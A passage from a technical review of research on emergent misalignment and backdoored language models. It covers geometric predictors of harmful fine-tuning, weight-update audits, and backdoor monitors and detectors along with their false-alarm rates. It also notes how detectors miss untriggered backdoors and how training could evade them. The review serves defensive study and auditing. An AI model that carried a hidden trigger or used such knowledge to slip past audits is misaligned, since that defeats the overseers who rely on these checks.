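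The score grows with the square of the update's length. Two of the three harmless datasets had only 100 examples, and short runs on so little data may have produced smaller updates and therefore lower scores. Dividing the score by the squared length, ‖w‖², would remove this effect. The baseline would then be the average eigenvalue of F, which is the expected value for a random direction.

One pair of datasets helps control for size. Both contain 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, but one is a random sample and the other contains the examples whose gradients best match those of harmful data. After full fine-tuning of the Llama model, the average harmfulness rating on a 1-to-5 scale was 1.76 for the random sample and 3.70 for the selected one. The score failed here because it didn't clearly separate the selected examples from the harmless datasets. Update size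 may therefore explain some of the score's success elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about whether selected examples are more dangerous. Guo and colleagues found that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all damaged safety to a similar degree.

Springer and colleagues also offer a theory of why harmless training eventually reaches sensitive directions. The first steps may avoid them, but the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. Under the theory's assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by 16. Their experiments test the overlap score and the concentration of F in a few directions, but not the fourth-power law.

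### Forecasts from activations before training

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* predicts how models will behave after harmful fine-tuning from measurements taken before it. The researchers recorded the activation for each test prompt and calculated its squared dot product with each of 150 random directions. They fitted a linear model that used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to that prompt would be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

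The forecasts explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores between prompts they hadn't been fitted to. For a model trained on risky financial advice and tested on general questions, predicting the average score for every prompt gave a typical error of 26.5 points, and the forecasts reduced this to 19.7. In the weakest case, a model trained on insecure code, they reduced it from 24.0 to 20.8. None of 200 random reassignments of the scores gave a comparable result.

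These numbers can be used to predict which prompts a given fine-tune will affect most, but they don't identify dangerous fine-tunes. Each forecasting model was trained on the scores of one fine-tuned model, so that model had to be fine-tuned and tested first. Random directions also worked, so no special misalignment subspace was needed. The activations probably encode the topic of each prompt, and a question about weapons may receive more harmful answers than one about recipes after almost any bad training. A classifier given only the prompt text would be a good baseline.

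The same paper tested whether training changes activations in similar ways for prompts that resemble the training prompts. It measured how much of a test prompt's original activation lay in the top 128 principal components of the training prompts, and how well the principal components of the training prompts' activation changes could reconstruct the change for that test prompt. Using the last token of the prompt, a curve fitted to the first quantity explained 84% of the variation in the second at layer 32 of 64, and 26% at layer 64. Averaging activations over all tokens lowered these figures to 25% and 18%.

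Random 128-dimensional subspaces explained only 3% at layer 32, but this control is weak. A random subspace captures nearly the same share of every prompt's activation, so that share varies too little to explain much. Principal components from unrelated prompts would be a fairer comparison. The outcome is also a geometric quantity, so the 84% is not direct evidence about harmful answers.

Training loss may be a stronger baseline. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and tested it on 320 questions about harm. Runs with lower training loss gave less aligned answers, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score. Training already computes the loss, so a geometric measure should predict alignment better than loss does. The result covers only one model and one dataset, and training loss probably wouldn't show which of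 two datasets is more dangerous.

### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use a theorem about small updates to explain why training a model on a few examples can change its answers on other inputs. They assume that gradient descent reduces the model's squared error on those examples while moving the weights so little that the model's gradients barely change (the lazy regime).

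Let Jₓ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on input x with respect to all its weights. The rows of these matrices for the fine-tuning examples span the tangent space T, which contains the directions in which the first training step can move the weights. Let K be the average of JₓᵀJₓ over some other set of inputs, the evaluation inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ is then given by

γ² = min vᵀKv, over all unit vectors v in T.

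For a small step along v, vᵀKv is the average squared change in the evaluation outputs per unit of squared step length. So γ measures the smallest side effect of any direction in T.

The theorem states that

½ × mean squared change in evaluation outputs ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²,

where r₀ lists the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the largest singular value of their stacked derivatives and c is a constant. The proof has three parts. Removing the errors requires the weights to move a distance of at least about ‖r₀‖/(2σ). Nearly all of that movement stays in T, because gradient descent moves along combinations of the examples' derivatives and these barely change. Each unit of movement in T then changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ on average. The remaining work is to show that curvature doesn't cancel the effect.

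A linear model with output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is fine-tuned on one example at (1, 0), where its output must rise by 1. Gradient descent raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ unchanged. If x₁² averages 0.25 over the evaluation inputs, the mean squared change in their outputs is 0.25. A smaller learning rate would take longer but produce the same side effect.

Despite its name, tangent-space overlap (γ) can exceed 1 and depends on the size of the derivatives as well as their direction, unlike an average of squared cosines. It also reflects only the direction in T with the smallest side effect. If T has two directions and one leaves the evaluation outputs unchanged, γ is zero even if the other changes them a great deal. A high γ therefore guarantees spillover, but spillover can also occur when γ is low.

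Awasthi and colleagues note that the result weakens as the number of examples grows. This matters for emergent misalignment, where training sets contain thousands of examples with many tokens each. With so many directions in T, at least one probably has almost no effect on the evaluation prompts, which would make the bound nearly vacuous.

The researchers tested the idea on linear models and on a small network with one attention layer. The training inputs lay near one six-dimensional subspace and the evaluation inputs near another, and they varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. Spillover rose with the number of shared directions. Penalising movement away from the original weights made the updates substantially smaller, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped strongly. In these small models, spillover therefore depended on overlap as well as update size.

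Another experiment by Awasthi and colleagues is less convincing. To show that distance between inputs doesn't explain spillover, they increased the variance of the evaluation inputs and found more spillover at greater distances. But a linear function changes more on longer inputs, whatever their direction, so the design guaranteed this result. They say that confirming the explanation in real language models will require further experiments. These would also have to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, since a new writing style also counts as spillover under the theorem.

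### Feature superposition

Another account places the side effects in activations instead of weight gradients. Language models seem to represent more features, such as topics or attitudes, than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it means that the directions for different features can't all be perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning adds εu to a model's activations, where u is a unit vector for bad medical advice. The activation along another feature v then rises by

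ε uᵀv.

If v represents harmful intent in general and the cosine between u and v is 0.3, it receives 30% of the push.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they compared training examples, including the responses, with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometric space pushes the model's output towards harm. The explanation is more specific than the spillover theorem because it predicts both that a change will occur and in which direction.

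Accidental crowding wouldn't be enough, though, because random directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream would pass on only about 1.4% of the push. The account works only if the features for narrow bad advice and general harm lie unusually close together, perhaps because they occurred together in pretraining data. The effect would then be due mostly to the similarity of the features rather than the shortage of dimensions.

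The account also implies that removing the training examples closest to the harmful direction should reduce misalignment more than removing the same number at random. It is hardest to apply to the model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, whose direction was close to the medical one. These preferences are harmless, so for the account to hold, a test would have to show that their features were already close to harmful ones before fine-tuning.

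### What each measure was tested against

In the table, a correlation relates geometry to an outcome in models that were already trained. A forecast uses only inputs calculated from the model before fine-tuning. In an intervention, researchers change the geometry and observe the result.

| Measure | Tested against | Kind of test | Better than a simple baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance (Ding and colleagues) | Accuracy of networks with different seeds, layers or deleted components | Correlation | Compared mainly with one another |
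| 24 similarity measures (Klabunde and colleagues) | Differences in accuracy, outputs and training | Correlation | Not consistently; a simple statistic predicted BERT's accuracy differences best |
| CKA and class separation (Hossain and colleagues) | Refusals by three guard models | Informal comparison | No clear advantage over movement |
| Fisher overlap score (Springer and colleagues) | Harmfulness after training on seven datasets | Correlation | Unclear, because the score grows with update size |
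| Activations before training (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) | Harmlessness of answers to each prompt | Forecast | Better than predicting the mean; no comparison with prompt text |
| Overlap between training and test prompts (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) | Similarity of activation changes | Correlation | Better than random directions, a weak control |
| Tangent-space overlap (Awasthi and colleagues) | Output changes in small models | Intervention on the data | Yes, spillover persisted when weights moved less |
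| First training step (Nadaf) | Change in preference for misaligned answers | Forecast | Ranked prompts well but barely separated datasets |
| Angles between steering vectors (Hunter) | Steering across groups of models | Intervention | No, the angles missed the asymmetry |
| Original singular vectors (Jin and colleagues) | Accuracy in a card game | Intervention | Unknown without a restoration of equal size |
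| Top directions of the alignment update (Ponkshe and colleagues) | Harm and maths accuracy | Intervention | No, random directions filtered harm about as well |

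## Subspace comparison as an audit between model versions

A developer could combine the measurements described so far into a check to run before releasing an update. No single score has reliably predicted behaviour, so the developer would use the check to find updates that are unusual compared with earlier ones, then test those more closely.

### The procedure and who can carry it out

1. Obtain the weights of both versions, in the highest precision available, and confirm that the older version really is the parent.
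2. For every weight matrix, compute the relative size of the update, its singular values, and the principal angles between the top-k subspaces before and after training. Compare the update's own top directions with those of earlier updates. This step needs the weights but no prompts.
3. Run both versions on a fixed set of prompts, save the activations at every layer, and compare their means, their dominant subspaces and their CKA. The prompts must stay the same from one release to the next.
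4. Measure how far the activations moved along known safety directions, such as the refusal direction. Extract each direction again from the new version and measure the angle between old and new. This takes matched sets of harmful and harmless prompts.
5. Compare every result with the same measurement on past harmless updates that used a similar training recipe.
6. Send the outliers to behavioural testing, and tell the testers which layers, directions and prompts stood out.

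Fine-tuning always moves the weights, so the measurements mean little without step 5. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It compares each suspect model with a harmless one trained by the same recipe on the same data, but without the poisoned half. At both model sizes, the backdoored version had drifted further from the base, even after the same number of training steps. Few auditors could find such a close match, because they would need to know the suspect model's training recipe.

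The alarm threshold could follow a rule that *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses for changes in behaviour. The rule sets the threshold at the average change across harmless fine-tunes plus a multiple of the spread of those changes, with the multiple chosen so that at most 5% of held-out harmless runs exceed the threshold. An auditor should apply the rule once per update, to a single score combined across matrices, because testing each of 224 matrices separately at the 5% level would produce about 11 false alarms for every harmless update.

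A company that fine-tunes models for customers may have hundreds of past updates to compare. A laboratory that releases a few versions a year has too few and would need to train harmless controls. People who download open weights can carry out steps 1 to 4 if the parent model is public, but they too usually have to build their own reference set.

Outsiders with only API access can't do any of the internal steps. They can test behaviour, but *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that such tests show only whether the current version is aligned, and can't distinguish a model that will stay aligned after its next update from one that a single harmless training step would misalign.

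### Cost for an 8-billion-parameter model

Most of the work in step 2 is the SVD. Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1 8B has two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, two 1,024 by 4,096 matrices, and three MLP matrices with sides of 4,096 and 14,336. A standard algorithm finds the singular values and vectors of an m by n matrix, where m is at least n, in about

6mn² + 20n³

operations. That comes to 2.8 trillion for one MLP matrix and about 390 trillion for all 224 matrices. The audit decomposes the old weights, the new weights and the update, so the total is about 1.2 quadrillion. A GPU that sustained a trillion operations per second on this task would finish in 20 minutes, while a 64-bit run on a CPU might take several hours. Memory isn't a problem, because the program can process one matrix at a time and the largest takes up 235 megabytes in 32-bit precision.

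Step 3 is faster. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, so 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens take about 16 quadrillion operations for the two versions together. These are mostly low-precision matrix multiplications, which a data-centre GPU can perform at around 100 trillion operations per second. The step therefore takes about three minutes. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, the whole comparison would probably cost less than ten dollars.

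A basic behavioural test of the same model isn't much more expensive than the audit. At 3,000 tokens per second, generating 500-token answers to 10,000 prompts takes 28 minutes, plus grading. The audit saves more compared with agent tests. *EarlyEval* reported several hundred dollars for one pass over a set of software-repair tasks, though for much larger models. For a model of this size, coverage is a stronger argument for the audit than cost, because step 2 doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right prompt.

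### Monitoring the directions of a weight update

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used weight updates to monitor the prompts a model receives. In each layer, they took the top 20 output directions of the update to each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. They then recorded the range of cosines between each direction and activations from ordinary conversations. They flagged a later input if the cosine for any of its tokens fell outside the recorded range for any direction.

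This design limits false alarms. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the n-th has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. Backdoored models had measured false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations.

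Zhong and Raghunathan say their monitor flagged 93% to 100% of answers to triggered prompts in nine set-ups, but their table includes one set-up at 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were also common in ordinary conversations. In three models that had undergone unlearning, the monitor flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of answers about the removed topics, with false alarms on at most 1.8% of ordinary inputs.

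These rates apply to individual inputs, so they don't measure how often the method would flag a harmful model version or wrongly flag a harmless one. The monitor also can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

In a more open-ended test, a language model summarised the conversations at both extremes of each direction in three released chat models. Twenty-six of the summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other models. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of answers where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. However, none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics and about 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning examples were political, so the summaries can miss a topic that the model trained on.

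### Reading activation differences

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* evaluates whole models by comparing two versions' middle-layer activations on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The method averages the differences across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, and translates the resulting vectors into likely words. It also adds the vectors to the fine-tuned version's activations to exaggerate what the model learned. An AI agent then uses both results to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning.

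With access to activation differences between the two versions of each model, the agent identified the broad objective of 91% of 33 specially trained models after sending up to five prompts to both versions. The best agent without activation differences identified 39%, using up to 50 prompts. From the differences alone, the first agent detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six emergently misaligned models.

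This is a large improvement over prompting alone, but every model in the test had a narrow objective to find, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The result may also not hold for ordinary updates. Broad chat training left little or no trace. When researchers mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded the one given for identifying the broad objective.

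### Principal angles in backdoored adapters

The October 2026 study *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applies principal angles directly to models that describe images and answer questions about them. "Adapter" here mostly means the small network that passes image features to the language model, not a LoRA adapter. The researchers trained adapters on 3,000 examples, some of which taught the model to produce a fixed phrase when the image contained a trigger.

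One test in LLaVA-1.5-7B compared the top five input directions of each backdoored update with those of a clean update. For all six types of backdoor, most of the angles were below 30 degrees and one was above 70. The singular values of the clean and backdoored updates were almost identical, so comparing size and spectrum would not have revealed the difference.

A defender wouldn't have the clean update. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, creates a substitute by fine-tuning the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples. It then compares the top ten input directions of the two updates and removes any direction of the suspect update with a principal angle above 50 degrees. This took 46 seconds on one consumer GPU for the LLaVA adapter alone. In all 24 main tests, across two models and two tasks, the backdoors' success rates fell to zero from between 82% and 100%. Removing the same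 number of random directions from the top ten left average success rates of 37% to 71%, so the choice of directions matters.

These interventions are strong evidence that a large angle can mark the directions a backdoor needs, but they don't show that large angles distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The researchers applied the rule to four clean models and found directions to remove in every one, so as an alarm it would have given four false positives. Some large angles are expected because even clean runs with different random seeds share only part of their top subspaces. Removing the directions also lowered one clean model's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. A usable alarm would need a threshold, perhaps for the number of large angles or the energy along those directions, based on many clean updates.

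### Classifying whole updates

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do classify whole updates, by comparing each with examples of harmful and harmless training. Let μ_C be the average update from models trained to comply with harmful requests, and μ_N the average from models trained to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. Their method, TRACE, finds the non-negative coefficients that best fit

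ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

and scores the update as γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). The table shows the probability that a random harmful update scores higher than a random harmless one, averaged over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Same data sources | Same prompts, compliance or refusal | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
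| Spectrum | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Top singular directions, adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the third row don't refute Zhong and Raghunathan, because their method monitors inputs and uses different matrices. TRACE did worse on familiar data than on new data, so the four tests probably weren't equally hard.

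The reference updates seem to account for much of TRACE's advantage. On models with a backdoor, the probability was 0.23, well below chance. It rose to 0.72 after Bao and colleagues added reference updates that contained the same type of backdoor. An auditor therefore needs examples of the kind of harm in question, and someone has to train these harmful updates. Four to eight reference updates of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

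TRACE also detects similarities that an auditor could easily miss when looking at angles. In three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful updates under LoRA had a cosine of only 0.003 to 0.006 with the same direction under full fine-tuning, which is within half a degree of perpendicular. Yet references from either training method ranked the other method's updates by their share of harmful data, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The Llama matrices in this comparison contain 671 million numbers, so random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004.

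Some backdoor detectors for LoRA adapters have perfect test results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. For each of three base models, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it made no errors on 50 new adapters of each kind. But zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The test backdoors also used the same two triggers as the training backdoors.

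Update size was the weakest of their five statistics, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that size alone perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one small model. The best measure may therefore depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) similarly warns that many detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

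### A comparison with harmless controls

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and they checked how high a word related to the hidden behaviour appeared on the list.

One model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and none of its answers to ordinary ones. *Diff Mining*, which looks for tokens whose scores have risen on ordinary text, still ranked "whale" first. The best weight-based method took the top four output directions of each update and estimated their effect on the model's final output. It ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

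The researchers knew which words to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, the methods ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. If the researchers had compared the backdoored model only with its base, the high ranking would have looked like a successful detection.

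### Harmless rotation and harmful stability

A harmless update can rotate the weights a lot if training was longer, the learning rate was higher, or the spectral gap was small. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that reordered hidden units can also cause a false alarm, because they make the weight difference large in every direction. Auditors can match the training recipe, align the hidden units, and check whether the residual-stream activations changed too.

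A harmful update can also rotate the weights very little. Preference training barely rotated the top subspaces of released models, and one guard model lost most of its refusals with almost no change in class separation. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but flag more harmless updates. No method in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues withstood every attempt at concealment, so a developer who knew the test could train a model to evade it.

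### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a company audits 200 harmless updates and two harmful ones. The audit detects 90% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 1.8 real alarms and 10 false ones, so the share of real alarms is

1.8 / (1.8 + 10) ≈ 15%.

The company then has about 12 updates to examine closely instead of 202. Among the updates that pass, the risk falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 950.

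The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. It would take about 330 harmless updates with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. None of the studies above tested a detector of harmful updates on that many independent harmless updates to one model.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports both error rates for checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. It counts a checkpoint as dangerous if its rate of emergent misalignment exceeds 6%. One version of its monitor, which uses gradient boosting, missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3.2% of safe ones. With these rates, about 22% of the alarms in the example would be real. The 312 checkpoints came from only 24 training runs, so the true error rates are less certain than they would be with 312 independent checkpoints.

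Ranking checkpoints well doesn't guarantee a reliable alarm. Another version, which uses ridge regression, ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones at least 99% of the time within each model. But its alarm threshold was badly placed for two models, so it flagged all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints and missed all eight dangerous Qwen checkpoints. The high probabilities for TRACE also measure ranking, so they don't show that a threshold chosen in advance would work.

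### Triage or assurance

The audit is useful for triage even if most of its alarms are false. If a close examination costs $500, examining 12 updates costs $6,000, compared with $101,000 for all 202. An alarm can also give testers a layer, a direction or a list of words to start from. A company with many similar fine-tunes would benefit most, because it already has a reference set.

The case for using the audit as assurance is much weaker. If errors are independent, 90% detection leaves a 19% chance that at least one of the two harmful updates will pass. The detection rate would also be measured on known types of harm, and TRACE's result on backdoors shows how badly a detector can do on a type that its references don't include. All updates should therefore go through the standard behavioural tests, whatever the audit finds.

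The company also needs to decide in advance what to do when an update raises an alarm but testers find nothing wrong. In the example, 85% of alarms are false, so releasing the update would usually be safe. But testers would also find nothing if the update contained a backdoor and they never tried the trigger. If the stakes are high, the company could discard the update and retrain from the trusted parent on data it has checked.
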